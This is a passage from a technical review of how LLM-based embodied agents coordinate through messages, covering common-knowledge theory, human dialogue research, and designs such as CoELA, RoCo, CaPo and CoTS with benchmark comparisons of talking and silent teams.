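In the formal models, a message is a symbol, and both agents' policies fix in advance how to respond to it. Messages in English have no such fixed response. *Risk Analysis Techniques for Governed LLM-based Multi-Agent Systems* (2025) warns that an agent may invent details missing from an ambiguous message, or read a prohibition as an instruction. *Coordination as an Architectural Layer for LLM-Based Multi-Agent Systems* (2026) adds that meaning can drift over several rounds of messages even when no single step contains an obvious error.

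Such errors build up most easily when messages pass through many agents, so two agents in a simulated home face less risk. The simulator also gives every object its own name, so a message like "apple_0 is on table_3" is hard to misread. "The apple is on the table" could mislead Alice if the house contains two apples.

### Receipt and common knowledge

Messages can also get lost. *Knowledge and Common Knowledge in a Distributed Environment* (Halpern and Moses, 1990) discusses the coordinated attack problem, which the computer scientist Jim Gray formalized in 1978. Two divisions of an army camp on two hills, with the enemy in the valley between them. They will win if they attack together, but a division that attacks alone will lose. The generals have no plan yet and can communicate only by a messenger, whom the enemy may capture. General A sends word to attack at dawn. A won't attack without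 knowing that the message arrived, so General B sends an acknowledgement. But B won't attack without knowing that the acknowledgement arrived, and so on.

No number of messages is enough to guarantee coordination if any message can be lost. Suppose a plan guaranteed a joint attack using the fewest delivered messages possible. It would need at least one message, since B would otherwise never hear of the attack. The general who sends the last message attacks without knowing whether it arrives. Because the plan guarantees that both generals attack or neither does, the other general must attack even if that message is lost. The plan would therefore work without the last message, which contradicts the assumption that it used the fewest possible.

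What the generals lack is common knowledge. Write Eφ for "everyone in the group knows φ", E²φ for "everyone knows that everyone knows φ", and so on. Then φ is common knowledge if every level holds:

Cφ = Eφ ∧ E²φ ∧ E³φ ∧ …

Each message the messenger delivers adds at most one level, and a guaranteed joint attack requires all of them.

The levels matter in practice, because a message can be useful even if it repeats what everyone knows. In a puzzle that Halpern and Moses discuss, Alice and Bob are children with mud on their foreheads, and each can see only the other's. Both know that somebody is muddy, but Alice can't be sure that Bob knows it, since her own forehead might be clean. Their father announces to both that at least one of them is muddy, then asks whether either can prove to be the muddy one, and neither can. Alice now reasons that if her forehead were clean, Bob would have known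 at once that he was muddy, so she must be muddy. If the father had told each child in private, neither could have worked this out. Bob's rule for announcing the apple leaves out this kind of value, because under it a message is worthless whenever Alice already knows its content.

Pynadath and Tambe avoid the generals' problem by assuming that messages arrive instantly and correctly, and that this is common knowledge. Simulators usually deliver messages reliably, and fetching an apple rarely requires two agents to act at the same instant. A milder problem remains if Alice reads her messages only when she replans, because Bob can't tell whether she has read them yet.

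Teams that can tolerate some risk don't need full common knowledge. *An Epistemic Analysis of Random Coordinated Attack* (Lehnherr and Rajsbaum, 2026) examines an algorithm by Varghese and Lynch in which one general draws a secret number from 1 to R and includes it in messages sent over R rounds. Each general counts the levels of "I know that you know" built up by the delivered messages. The two disagree only if the secret number matches one particular level. The probability of this is 1/R, or one in ten over ten rounds, provided that the enemy can't see the number when choosing which messages to stop. Lehnherr and Rajsbaum prove that no algorithm can do better. The algorithm still tracks nested knowledge, but it needs only a simple counter to do so.

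Agents can also act as if something were common knowledge when it isn't. Halpern and Moses consider this safe as long as nothing the agents will ever encounter contradicts the assumption. *Byzantine Cheap Talk* (2026) reports something similar for language models playing a Stag Hunt, a game in which everyone does best by cooperating but a player who cooperates alone does badly. In an earlier study that it cites, letting four players each broadcast a single word raised cooperation from 0% to 96.7%. When the experimenters hid some messages from some players, cooperation fell only if the players knew about the restriction. This is good evidence that a little talk can be enough. But players in a Stag Hunt only need to learn each other's intentions, which fit in one word, and don't have to find an object such as an apple.

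### A shared plan

Even with perfect communication, agents can fail to coordinate. Suppose Alice and Bob know exactly the same things, including that the kitchen needs an apple from the bedroom and a cup from the hall. A single planner would send one agent to each room, but if Alice and Bob plan separately, both might go for the apple. This can't happen in the theorems, because the agents follow a joint policy computed beforehand. Goldman and Zilberstein assume that agents can share information fully while they plan, though not while they act.

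*Knowledge and Common Knowledge of Strategies* (2025) argues that, even over a reliable channel, common knowledge of a fact can require common knowledge of the strategy an agent is following. Some agents in *AgentsNet* chose a strategy in their own reasoning and followed it without telling their neighbours. Others agreed on one too late to carry it out. Bob can learn Alice's strategy from a message such as "I'll take the apple" or from a convention that she always takes whatever comes first in the alphabet. Neither requires him to model what she believes.

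### How people coordinate

A different argument for relying on talk alone starts from human conversation. In 2004 Martin Pickering and Simon Garrod proposed that people in dialogue tend to copy each other's words, grammar and pronunciation, and that when a conversation succeeds they also come to share an understanding of the situation. On this account, called interactive alignment, the copying is automatic. *Alignment in Multimodal Interaction* describes it as a low-level process confined to the individual's mind, so nobody has to work out what their partner thinks. *Self-, other-, and joint monitoring using forward models* adds that people who are similar enough to their partner can predict the partner's behavior by asking "what would I do?"

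When speakers understand something differently, they usually fix the mismatch as they talk. In a conversation that *Mechanisms of alignment* analyses, one speaker mentions an evening class, the other asks "On Mondays?", and the first replies that it is on Wednesdays. The second speaker didn't need an accurate model of the first one's timetable, because a wrong guess took only a few words to correct. In the alignment model, according to *Interactional convergence in conversational storytelling*, people talk explicitly about a misalignment only if such repairs fail.

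Two copies of the same language model should be good at predicting each other in this way, at least in their wording and habits, but they haven't seen the same things. If Bob predicts where Alice will look for the apple he has just moved by asking where he would look himself, he will pick the new place, and Alice will go to the old one. Alignment explains how partners come to share what they have talked about, but not how Alice could learn something that Bob saw and never mentioned.

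Psychologists have also asked how little people need to represent to act together, and Vesper and colleagues made an influential proposal in 2010. *Do Individual and Joint Action Goals Modulate Imitative Response Tendencies?* (2026) describes the proposed minimum: each partner represents the joint goal and its own part in it, and knows that it can't reach the goal alone. *Minimalist Social-Affective Value for Use in Joint Action* gives the standard example of two people moving a table that may be too heavy for one. This example suits the proposal because each person can see the other and feel the table move. Alice and Bob are often in different rooms, and either of them could usually carry the apple alone.

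The third line of evidence is that adults use theory of mind poorly. In the director task, a listener moves objects on the instructions of a director who can't see all of them. Listeners should ignore any object hidden from the director, but they often respond as if the director could see it. In 2003, Boaz Keysar and colleagues tried to make the director's ignorance obvious. *Why are listeners sometimes (but not always) egocentric?* recounts that listeners hid the competing object in an opaque bag themselves and swapped roles with the director during practice. Some directors had a false belief about what was in the bag. None of these measures reduced the errors.

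The main difficulty seems to be using information about another person's perspective. *Perspective-taking across cultures* notes that adults easily work out what someone else can see, yet often fail to use this when they interpret speech. This resembles the gap between literal and functional theory of mind in language models. Researchers still disagree about how deep the bias goes. *Adolescents are delayed at inferring complex social intentions in others* argues that the evidence from adults weighs heavily against the idea that people start from their own view and then correct it, and describes an alternative in which several perspectives compete.

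Listeners in the director task made mistakes because they neglected the director's view, so the task doesn't show that partners can do without modeling each other. People get by in ordinary conversation partly because they notice such mistakes quickly and can correct them with a word. But an agent that crosses a house to the wrong room has already wasted the trip by the time it discovers its mistake.

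### Common ground and rational speech acts

The psychologist Herbert Clark gives the partner a much larger role. He holds that people rely on common ground when they talk and work together to build it. Halpern and Moses cite an argument by Clark and Catherine Marshall that a speaker who refers to "the president" assumes common knowledge of who that is. Likewise, if Bob asks for "the apple", he assumes that he and Alice have the same apple in mind. *Alignment in Multimodal Interaction* points out that automatic copying and deliberate grounding are compatible, so evidence for one doesn't count against the other.

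Common ground doesn't require many levels of beliefs about beliefs. Clark and Marshall describe two shortcuts. Some facts are common ground within a community, such as the meaning of a red light among licensed drivers. Others become common ground because people were present together when something happened. If Alice and Bob looked at the bedroom table together, Bob can treat the apple on it as common ground using only a record of who was where and when. *A framework for establishing shared, task-oriented understanding in hybrid open multi-agent systems* (2025) suggests that people assume an implicit common ground and extend it only after a misunderstanding, and that people could do the same with computer agents.

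The rational speech act model, which Michael Frank and Noah Goodman introduced in 2012, builds the partner into the interpretation of every message. A basic version has three lines:

L₀(w | u) ∝ ⟦u⟧(w) · P(w)

S(u | w) ∝ L₀(w | u)

L₁(w | u) ∝ S(u | w) · P(w)

w is the object the speaker means, u is the word, and P(w) is how likely each object is to come up. ⟦u⟧(w) is 1 if the word fits the object and 0 otherwise. L₀ is a literal listener, S is a speaker who favours words L₀ would understand, and L₁ is a listener who reasons about S.

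Suppose a counter holds a red apple, a red mug and a green mug, Bob is equally likely to mean any of them, and he says only "red". The word literally fits both the apple and the red mug. But Bob could have identified the apple by saying "apple", and he had no better word than "red" for the red mug, since "mug" also fits two objects. The speaker in the model says "red" with probability 1/3 for the apple and 1/2 for the red mug, so Alice should choose the red mug with probability 3/5. If the green mug is hidden from her, she would think "mug" identifies the red one, and her probability falls to 1/2. The inference works only if both agents have the same set of objects in mind, so Bob has to consider what Alice can see.

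Bob can avoid the need for these inferences by saying "the red mug". The model matters most when messages must be short, and language models can write long ones. With object names such as mug_1, there is hardly anything left to infer. Even if the model fits people's choices well, that doesn't show that they go through these steps, since habits of speech could produce the same choices. A language model may have picked up such habits from human text without keeping any record of its partner. Still, the model describes a real danger for agents that see different things, because Bob can send a true and grammatical message that leads Alice to fetch the wrong object.

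### When talk alone should be enough

Talking should be enough when sending a message takes little effort compared with the searching it saves, because an agent then loses little by telling its partner something the partner already knows. Agents also have to report what they have moved and where they have searched without finding anything, and describe only what they have seen. Each object needs an unambiguous name, and the partner has to read a message before it starts a long action. The agents also need a way to divide the work, and they should be able to notice mistakes quickly and undo them easily.

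Simulated homes meet some of these conditions by design. Agents can usually send messages with little penalty, delivery is reliable, and each object has its own label. Whether the messages are complete and true depends on the language model. If software copied every observation into both agents' maps at once, a record of the partner's beliefs about the house should add nothing. Such a record is most useful when messages carry a high penalty, when objects move while one agent is away, or when two agents must act together on information that neither can be sure the other has.

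## How agents that coordinate by messages are built

Zhang and colleagues designed CoELA (Cooperative Embodied Language Agent) to decide when a message is worth the time it takes. It has five modules: perception, memory, communication, planning and execution. A language model runs communication and planning, while the other three use ordinary code and an image-recognition network. Several later teams reused CoELA's parts.

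### From camera image to message

In TDW-MAT, the perception module outlines each object using the image-recognition network, which Zhang and colleagues trained further on 53,000 images from the simulator. It uses the depth image to find each object's position, then flattens the result into an overhead map with cells 12.5 centimetres wide. Each cell records what is there, whether something blocks it, and whether the agent has explored it.

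CoELA has three kinds of memory, modeled on human long-term memory. Semantic memory holds the map, task progress, the agent's own state and its partner's state. Episodic memory holds only the agent's most recent actions and the most recent messages sent and received. Procedural memory holds the code for carrying out actions and the neural networks' weights, and does not change during a task.

In the first of CoELA's two steps for sending a message, the communication module turns the contents of memory into text and prompts the language model for the best message it could send now. The prompt instructs the model to be "accurate, helpful, and brief" and not to repeat itself. It also opens the dialogue with two prewritten messages, in which Alice and Bob each promise to report any goal object they find and any subgoal they finish, and to ask for help when they need it.

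Second, the planning module adds the draft to the list of actions the language model chooses from. The draft takes no simulated time unless the model picks it, in which case the agent spends a step sending it. If the model picks a physical action instead, the execution module carries it out.

The ready-made promises work much like the rule of announcing each object on first sight. They do not cover rooms an agent has found empty or objects it has moved. The language model may still mention these, but it has to infer that they matter.

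### What CoELA records about its partner

Alice's memory holds Bob's position and what he was carrying when she last saw him, along with the recent messages. It has no entries for the rooms Bob has searched, the objects he has seen, or what he thinks Alice knows. CoELA agents therefore have no explicit model of each other's beliefs.

In one of the TDW-MAT prompts that Zhang and colleagues print, Alice is in the bedroom, and her memory includes two iPods in the office. A drafted message tells Bob about the iPods and asks him to collect them. Alice last saw Bob in the office, so he may well know about them already, but her memory doesn't include whether he does. The model sends Alice to fetch a pen instead of sending the message, and its written reasoning mentions neither Bob nor the message.

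In another episode, Alice did form a belief about Bob's beliefs, but it was wrong. She saw him holding a container in one hand and a target object in the other, concluded that he might not know how containers work, and told him to put the object in, which he was already doing. Zhang and colleagues attribute the mistake to the agents' design, in which the language model reasons only about high-level actions and cannot follow the small movements within them. The case also shows that a language model may reason about a partner's beliefs without being prompted to, even when the agent's memory has no place to store the conclusion.

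Some sensible behaviour did not require such reasoning. When Bob found the last object the team needed, a plate, he picked it up without telling Alice. He only needed to know that the task was nearly done.

### CoELA's results and ablations

Zhang and colleagues ran their main experiments in 2023 with GPT-4, so the scores are now mainly of historical interest. They compared CoELA with a planner that uses no language model. The planner uses Monte Carlo tree search, which simulates many sequences of actions and favours those that turn out well, and it infers its partner's intention from the partner's actions. On C-WAH with symbolic observations, a single planner needed 111 steps on average, two planners needed 75, and two CoELA agents needed 57. With camera images, the figures were 141, 103 and 92.

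Two-way conversation in English cannot explain most of the drop from 75 to 57 steps, because one planner paired with one CoELA agent needed only 59, and the planner can at most process messages that follow a fixed template. GPT-4's general knowledge of where people keep things and in what order to do housework is a likelier source of the gain. The CoELA scores also come from a single run of ten episodes, because running GPT-4 was expensive, whereas the planner's scores average five runs.

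Zhang and colleagues then ran ablations, removing parts of the system to see which ones mattered. Without the memory module, the agents needed nearly twice as many steps. Without the execution module, the language model had to choose every small movement, and the agents struggled to finish any task. When GPT-3.5 replaced GPT-4, the agents made more errors about the state of the house and sent a greater number of useless messages. But disabling messages between two AI agents did not significantly reduce performance.

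Their explanation is that good communication was too hard for the models of the time. Messages take time, so a sender has to model its partner accurately to know which are worth sending, and English is ambiguous. If that is right, CoELA lacked the accurate model of its partner that an explicit belief model would supply. A simpler explanation is that messages had little to add, because both agents could guess where objects were likely to be and either could do any part of the work. The ablation cannot distinguish between these explanations, and with ten episodes it could easily miss a moderate effect. Later studies, including *MECoBench (2026)*, vary the communication between agents more systematically.

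The memory ablation also doesn't isolate the effect of partner records. It removed the map, the task progress, the message log and the partner's state together, and an agent that forgets which cupboards it has opened will waste steps even when it works alone.

Messages mattered more when the partner was a person. Eight people each did ten trials on C-WAH, working alone in some and in others with CoELA, a CoELA that could not send messages, or the planner. They needed more steps with the silent CoELA than with the talking one. On a seven-point scale, they rated their trust in the talking version at 6.3 and in the silent one at 4.7, a difference very unlikely to be due to chance. For this study, the researchers gave the planner template messages reporting its progress, current goal and everything it had seen, including the cupboards it had found empty, but CoELA still did better than the planner.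 A human partner may have made up for what CoELA's memory lacked, since a person can keep track of what the agent has been told, but the study did not test this.

### Agreeing on a plan

CoELA's agents exchange messages but decide separately. In some other designs, the agents talk until they have a joint plan, so none of them has to infer what the others intend to do.

*RoCo* (Mandi, Jain and Song, 2023) applied this to robot arms around a table, which could collide if they decided separately. A language model speaks for each robot. Its prompt contains the task, the dialogue and actions of earlier rounds, what the robot can reach and what it currently sees. The robots discuss before every move. Each robot ends its turn by either passing the discussion on or closing it with a plan that gives every robot one subtask, but none may close the discussion until all have spoken.

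Software then checks the plan in five stages:

1. Does the text follow the required format?
2. Does each action obey the rules of the task and the limits of the robot?
3. Can each arm physically reach its target position?
4. Would the arms collide there?
5. If the task calls for a planned path, is every point along it reachable and free of collisions?

If the plan fails a check, the reason goes into every robot's prompt and the discussion starts again. Once a plan passes, a single motion planner moves all the arms. The robots therefore never act on different plans, and nothing in the scene changes while they talk.

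Mandi and colleagues compared the dialogue with a central planner, a single GPT-4 prompt that contained everything all the robots could see and do. They ran each method 20 times on each of six tasks. The central planner succeeded more often in two tasks where the robots see different things, making a sandwich (96% against 80%) and taking cups out of a cabinet (90% against 75%). This suggests that talking did not fully replace shared observations, though neither gap is conclusive with so few runs. Dialogue did better at sorting cubes (93% against 70%), where all the robots saw the same cubes but could reach different areas. The central planner made mistakes in that task when it tried to satisfy every robot's limits at once.

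Removing the record of past rounds lowered success from 95% to zero when the robots swept a floor and from 80% to 33% when they made a sandwich, but raised it from 75% to 100% in the cabinet task. In a separate written test, GPT-4 correctly answered only about two thirds of the questions about what its own robot could do. A robot that misjudges its own reach will give its partners wrong information, even if it models their beliefs well.

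Planning one move at a time is of limited use in a house, where a bad decision may lead to a long walk. *CaPo* (Liu, Zhou and colleagues, 2024) keeps most of CoELA's modules but has the agents agree on a plan for the whole task before they set out. A randomly chosen agent, say Alice, drafts the plan, which might have her load a basket while Bob carries the remaining objects and searches the other rooms. Bob criticises the draft based on what he has seen, Alice revises it, and they continue until they agree or have used up three rounds. They discuss the plan again when one of them finds a target object or completes a subtask, but not when one merely enters a new room.

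In an ablation with GPT-3.5 on TDW-MAT, agents without a plan delivered 73% of the objects. Agents delivered 74% with a plan that one of them drafted without discussion, 77% when they discussed the plan, and 84% when they could also revise it along the way. Most of the gain came from the revisions, but an agent that revises the plan also tells its partner about a new discovery, so the experiment does not show how much of the gain came from sharing plans and how much from sharing facts.

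Full agreement was not necessary. With a limit of three rounds, 21% of discussions ended without consensus. Raising the limit to five cut that to 16% but left the delivery rate about the same.

CaPo also shows how much a simulator can understate the time agents spend talking. In the food tasks, agents updated the plan 14 times on average. One frame carries 500 characters, so each update took about four frames, and all the updates together took about 56 of the 3,000 frames allowed, or less than 2%. But each update took 20 seconds of real time, so the agents spent nearly five minutes of a 26-minute task talking. In a real house, someone could move the food during that time.

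A single line of discussion can settle on a poor plan simply because the language model happened to propose it first. Zu, Lin and colleagues (2025), in *Collaborative Tree Search for Enhancing Embodied Multi-Agent Collaboration*, therefore had the agents explore several plans. In their system, CoTS, Alice is the planner and Bob the critic. Each node of a tree holds a plan from Alice, together with Bob's suggestions and a score between 0 and 1 for how well the plan divides the work and avoids long walks. To decide which plan to develop further, the program computes for each node s

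UCT(s) = V(s) + w √(ln N(p) / N(s))

V(s) is the average score of the plans in that branch, N(s) is the number of times the search has visited the node, p is the node's parent, and w sets how strongly the search favours less-visited branches. Ordinary Monte Carlo tree search scores plans by simulating their outcomes. Here a language model, the critic, estimates the scores, so a plan can score well by sounding plausible.

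Another module rates the current plan from 1 to 5 during the task and starts a new search only if the rating is too low. This is meant to prevent a problem that Zu and colleagues observed in RoCo, where a new plan could make Bob turn back just before delivering what he was carrying.

Their comparison of the four systems, all running on GPT-4, gives these figures:

| System | C-WAH, symbolic (steps) | C-WAH, camera images (steps) | TDW-MAT, own object recognition | TDW-MAT, perfect object recognition |
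|---|---|---|---|---|
| CoELA | 57 | 92 | 71% | 85% |
| RoCo | 57 | 89 | 72% | 87% |
| CaPo | 51 | 83 | 74% | 89% |
| CoTS | 49 | 81 | 83% | 93% |

Planning together seems to help, but the differences on C-WAH come from ten episodes, and Zu and colleagues copied CoELA's scores from the 2023 paper instead of running CoELA again. With GPT-3.5, CaPo did slightly better than CoTS on TDW-MAT with perfect object recognition (84% against 82%). Zu and colleagues attribute this to the weaker model scoring plans poorly.

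The search also uses a lot of text. According to the supplement to *Collaborative Tree Search for Enhancing Embodied Multi-Agent Collaboration* (2025), one plan update on C-WAH takes 7,923 characters. At one step per 500 characters, that would be 16 steps, about a third of the 49 CoTS needs for a whole task. The ranking of the systems therefore depends heavily on how many steps the simulator counts for discussion.

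### Appointing a leader

When three or more agents can all talk, they tend to talk too much. *Embodied LLM Agents Learn to Cooperate in Organized Teams* (Guo, Huang and colleagues, 2024) found that agents without organization repeated themselves, sent conflicting messages and interrupted each other's work. The researchers extended CoELA's design to larger teams and added a sentence to each agent's prompt naming one agent as leader.

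Each time step in their system has two phases. In the first, the agents take turns speaking, and each can address everyone, write to chosen teammates separately, or stay silent. In the second, they act. Talking therefore never replaces an action, and the researchers measured the resources it used by counting tokens, the word fragments that a language model processes.

Over 20 runs, a leader made teams of three GPT-3.5 agents 9.8% faster. This gain is significant at the usual threshold only on a one-sided test, which assumes in advance that a leader cannot do harm. For GPT-4 teams, the gain was 5.3%, which was not significant. GPT-4 teams did better when they elected a new leader about every nine steps, but they exchanged far more messages. Teams with a human leader did better than teams led by GPT-4, though only three people took part.

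Having a leader changed what the agents talked about. In leaderless teams, agents used more than half of their messages to try to steer other agents' plans and fewer than a tenth to ask for guidance. Once one agent was in charge, it sent most of the orders, and the others shared and requested more information. This brings the team closer to having a central planner that receives reports and issues commands. Each follower has fewer partners to understand, but the leader still has to work out from the messages what each follower has seen. Guo and colleagues gave it no separate record for tracking this.

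### Newer designs

By 2026, newer designs scored higher than these systems on the benchmarks. Seo and colleagues observe that a language model makes assumptions as it reasons, such as that the food is probably in the living room, but does not collect and compare them. Their system, PCE (Planner-Composer-Evaluator), turns the assumptions into a tree. Each branching point is a statement that may be true or false, and each path ends in an action. For example, if the living room contains the food, Alice should explore it. Otherwise, the next branching point might be whether Bob knows where the cupcake is, and that path ends in a message to him.

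The language model then estimates three quantities for each path, and the system chooses the action with the highest score:

U(S, a) = L(S) · G(a) − λC(a)

L(S) is the likelihood that the path's assumptions S are true, G(a) is how much action a would advance the goal if they are, and C(a) is the action's cost, which grows with walking distance or message length. The constant λ sets the weight of the cost. This is close to the rule that Bob should speak only if Alice probably doesn't know where the apple is, except that here the probability comes from the language model.

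Seo and colleagues tested PCE with three language models. With each one, it did better than designs that rely on frequent communication and used a similar number of tokens. Some of its assumptions are first-order partner beliefs, such as "Bob may know where the cupcake is". PCE writes these down and uses them to choose actions, so it is closer to an explicit belief model than CoELA is. But its memory module stores messages, past actions and information about the partner, not the tree, so there is no lasting record to correct as Bob moves around the house. Most of the assumptions may also be about objects, so the better scores don't show that reasoning about the partner caused the improvement.

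Zhou, Gan and Cherian (2026), in *LLawCo*, train a language model on its own experience. The model reads through failed episodes, explains what went wrong, and condenses the explanations into at most five general rules, such as "Talk when necessary" and "Wait for partner". In one failure, an agent kept asking its partner to put objects on a table and never picked any up itself. The model then reads successful episodes that fit the rules and justifies each action by citing a rule. Zhou and colleagues fine-tune the model on these episodes and justifications.

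They tested the method on TDW-MAT and on PARTNR-Dialog, their extension of PARTNR that lets agents talk. Averaged over four language models, the method raised success by 6.8% and 4.5% respectively over the strongest earlier system. "Talk when necessary" leaves the model to judge what is necessary using only its observations and a log of who sent each message and when. The rules improve how an agent behaves with partners in general, but they don't record what its current partner knows.

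### The designs compared

| Design | Who speaks, and when | Cost of speech | What the agents share | What an agent records about its partner |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| CoELA | Either agent, when its planner prefers the draft to an action | One step or frame per message | Finds, progress, requests, proposals | Last-seen position, held objects, recent messages |
| RoCo | Every robot, before each move | No task time | What each sees and can reach, then a joint plan for one move | Past dialogue and actions |
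| CaPo | Both agents, at the start and after each find or finished subtask | One frame per 500 characters | A plan for the whole task, and new finds | As CoELA, plus the partner's progress and assigned subtasks |
| Team with a leader | Each agent in turn, before acting | Tokens, but no action | Mainly orders from the leader, reports from the rest | Visible state and messages |
| CoTS | Planner and critic, when the current plan rates poorly | About 7,900 characters per update | Several candidate plans, with criticism | As CoELA, plus the current plan |
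| PCE | Any agent, when a message scores higher than an action | One step, and a penalty for length | Information, questions, instructions | Visible state, messages, and passing assumptions |
| LLawCo | Either agent, when it selects the talk action | One action | Whatever its learned rules favour | Messages, with sender and time |

None of these systems keeps a lasting record of what the partner believes, but they would respond differently if Bob moved the apple while Alice was in the kitchen. In RoCo, the move would appear in the history that every robot reads, so no robot would need to report it. In CaPo, the move would prompt a discussion only if it completed a subtask. In CoELA, the language model would have to infer from old messages and Bob's recent actions that Alice's information was out of date, and then judge that correcting it was worth a step. PCE could weigh the correction explicitly,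 but only if its language model first generated the question of whether Alice still believed the apple was on the table.

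## What happens when the messages are removed

Silencing CoELA's agents made no significant difference to their results, but that test dates from 2023 and covered only ten episodes. Similar experiments since then, with newer models and other tasks, have produced conflicting results. In some, silent teams fail at most of what talking teams can do, while in one the silent team does far better.

### The same housework with and without talk

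*MECoBench*, a benchmark set in the simulator VirtualHome, allows an unusually clean comparison because it contains 96 household tasks in two forms. In the parallel form, every agent may enter every room. In the sequential form, each agent has its own zone of the apartment, so an object that starts in one zone and belongs in another has to change hands. The giver must stand within two metres of the receiver. Before each action, every agent can broadcast one message to the team, and messages use up no steps. These are the success rates for two agents:

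| Model | Parallel, talking | Parallel, silent | Sequential, talking | Sequential, silent |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Gemma4-31B | 83.3% | 71.9% | 82.3% | 17.7% |
| Qwen3.5-9B | 93.8% | 86.5% | 61.5% | 6.2% |
| Qwen3-VL-32B | 80.2% | 58.3% | 36.5% | 7.3% |
| Qwen3-VL-8B | 45.8% | 27.4% | 7.3% | 4.2% |

Removing the messages made every model perform worse in both forms, and success on the sequential tasks fell to nearly zero. Most of that drop happened at the handovers. Qwen3.5-9B agents failed at 40% of their handovers with messages and 90% without them, and Qwen3-VL-8B agents never attempted a handover without messages. Silent agents also tried to leave their zones more often, nearly eight times as often for Gemma4-31B. They seem to have fallen back on trying to do the whole job alone, which the zones don't allow.

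These agents had less to tell each other than CoELA's did. By default, the prompt describes each object, lists where it may be, and includes the team's progress so far. In this setting, Alice knows from the start that the apple is in the bedroom, but not whether Bob is already on his way to fetch it.

Talking helped on the parallel tasks. One Qwen3-VL-32B agent with 60 steps succeeded 58.3% of the time. Two silent agents with 30 steps each had the same success rate, though they completed slightly more of the subgoals. Two talking agents reached 80.2%. Paired agents rarely reached for the same object at the same moment, with or without messages, so talking probably helped by keeping them from starting the same part of the task.

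*MECoBench* concludes that messages matter more as teams grow. For Qwen3-VL-32B, the gap between talking and silent teams widened from 22 points with two agents to 33 with three and 38 with four. For Qwen3-VL-8B, the gap was 19, 13 and 15 points, so only the larger model supports the conclusion. Even with messages, the larger model's success rate peaked at 84.4% with four agents and fell to 74.0% with five, partly because all teams had the same 60 steps, regardless of size.

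Messages could also do harm. In 1% to 1.5% of cases, an agent mistakenly told its partner that the task was complete, and the team stopped early. Success was far lower in those cases.

### Replacing messages with a board or a referee

*MECoBench* also includes a version in which agents read and rewrite one shared block of memory instead of sending messages. The memory holds each agent's location, plan and carried objects, the team's progress, and a list where each agent reserves its next subtask. With the Qwen3-VL models, sharing memory raised success on parallel tasks and used far fewer tokens than broadcasting, but it lowered success on sequential tasks.

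Agents still communicate through the board, since claiming the apple there tells a partner the same thing as writing "I'll take the apple". But the partner finds out later, because an agent updates the board only after choosing its own action, whereas a broadcast reaches the partner before it chooses its action for that step. A short delay matters little when two agents are working in different rooms, but it could easily spoil a handover at a door. *MECoBench* similarly suggests that handovers need explicit messages because they require precise timing and positioning.

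A system called LDT-Coord does away with free text altogether. Yang, Wang and colleagues (2026), in *Communication-Efficient Digital-Twin Coordination for Heterogeneous LLM Embodied Agents over Computing Power Networks*, tested it on the simulated robot arms from RoCo. Each arm picks an action and sends a server a short coded report with up to four kinds of information:

- the action itself;
- any object or place the arm needs to itself;
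- any arms that must act at the same time;
- any condition that must hold, such as an open cabinet door.

The server uses these reports to build a "digital twin", a simplified copy of the scene. It then applies fixed rules to find a set of actions that don't clash, and tells each rejected arm to yield or wait. If two arms choose the same place, for example, the rules favour the arm that would bring its object closer to its destination. The server never proposes a different action, so a rejected arm has to choose again.

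With the small model Qwen2.5-1.5B in every arm, LDT-Coord succeeded in 64% of episodes, compared with 58% for RoCo's dialogue method and 70% for AutoGen, a general framework for conversations between agents. LDT-Coord sent 43 bytes per episode, RoCo 3,147 and AutoGen 3,911. As the differences between the arms' models grew, AutoGen's success rate fell from 73% to 57% and RoCo's from 63% to 53%, while LDT-Coord's stayed at about 66%.

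The largest model in the comparison has only 1.5 billion parameters, and models that small converse poorly, so the comparison favours a method that needs no conversation. Even with these models, AutoGen's success rate on the sorting task rose from 44% with one round of dialogue to 62% with four, then levelled off.

LDT-Coord also does much of the arms' planning for them, because they choose from a list of legal moves that each take an object to its destination or closer to it. When the researchers removed the server's conflict rules, the arms made about 30% more colliding attempts, but the success rate hardly changed. The reports may therefore prevent wasted movements without having much effect on whether the team succeeds. An arm also can't use the reports to tell another about an object that only it has seen, so LDT-Coord can replace talk about who acts when, but not talk about hidden facts.

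### Separating coordination from competence

A team may score well simply because each member is good at the game. To separate individual skill from cooperation, *Benchmarking Open-Ended Multi-Agent Coordination in Language Agents* (Tessera, Szecsenyi and colleagues, 2026) introduces ALEM, a survival game in which three agents explore, mine, craft and fight. Some targets require two or three agents to act in the same step. Others require one agent to start a job and another to finish it within a short time. The game redraws these requirements each episode and shows them to the agents. An agent can attach a message to any action, so talking takes no game time.

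Tessera and colleagues report separate scores for coordination and for ordinary progress, each as a percentage of the highest possible reward. They then removed one aid at a time on the hardest setting:

| Condition | Gemini 3.1 Pro, coordination | Gemini 3.1 Pro, ordinary progress | Gemma-4-31B, coordination | Gemma-4-31B, ordinary progress |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Full system | 17.5 | 13.8 | 8.8 | 7.3 |
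| No messages | 5.3 | 11.6 | 3.8 | 8.3 |
| No private notes | 13.1 | 13.6 | 8.6 | 8.6 |
| Reasoning reduced or off | 9.7 | 10.3 | 5.5 | 4.6 |

Removing messages hurt coordination most in both models and had little consistent effect on ordinary progress. The scores are low throughout, and Gemini's come from only ten runs per condition, but coordination fell sharply in both models.

The researchers used another language model to classify the agents' messages. Gemini proposed a joint target in 39% of its messages, assigned an action to a teammate in 41%, and coordinated timing in 36%. Gemma did each of these less often. The largest difference was in timing, which Gemma coordinated in 22% of its messages. This fits the game, where two agents that agree on a target may still earn nothing if they arrive at different times.

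### When talking uses up the clock

A similar game produced the opposite result. In MA-Crafter, agents collect resources and make tools, and the more valuable resources require better tools and more agents collecting at once. In *COOP²*, Yang, Nourzad and colleagues (2026) compared three ways of organizing a team. In the first, agents exchange no messages. In the second, a leader sends instructions to followers and waits for their replies. In the third, a chain, agents speak in a fixed order and each hears those before it.

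An episode has a limit on real time as well as on game steps, and the game can't advance until every agent has a plan. Time spent talking is therefore time in which nobody collects anything. The table gives average scores over five runs:

| Team | No messages | Leader | Chain |
|---|---|---|---|
| 3 GPT-5.4 | 809 | 267 | 182 |
| 3 GPT-5.4-mini | 147 | 39 | 29 |
| 3 Llama-4-Scout | 30 | 24 | 18 |
| 6 GPT-5.4 | 691 | 230 | 35 |
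| 6 GPT-5.4-mini | 87 | 142 | 27 |
| 6 Llama-4-Scout | 33 | 51 | 20 |

Scores varied widely between runs, with a standard deviation of 406 for the three silent GPT-5.4 agents, so only the largest differences deserve much weight. The differences for GPT-5.4 are very large. Three silent agents completed 100 game steps on average, compared with 68 under a leader and 54 in a chain. Losing a third of the steps can reduce the score by more than a third, because agents have to gather wood and make tools before they can collect anything valuable.

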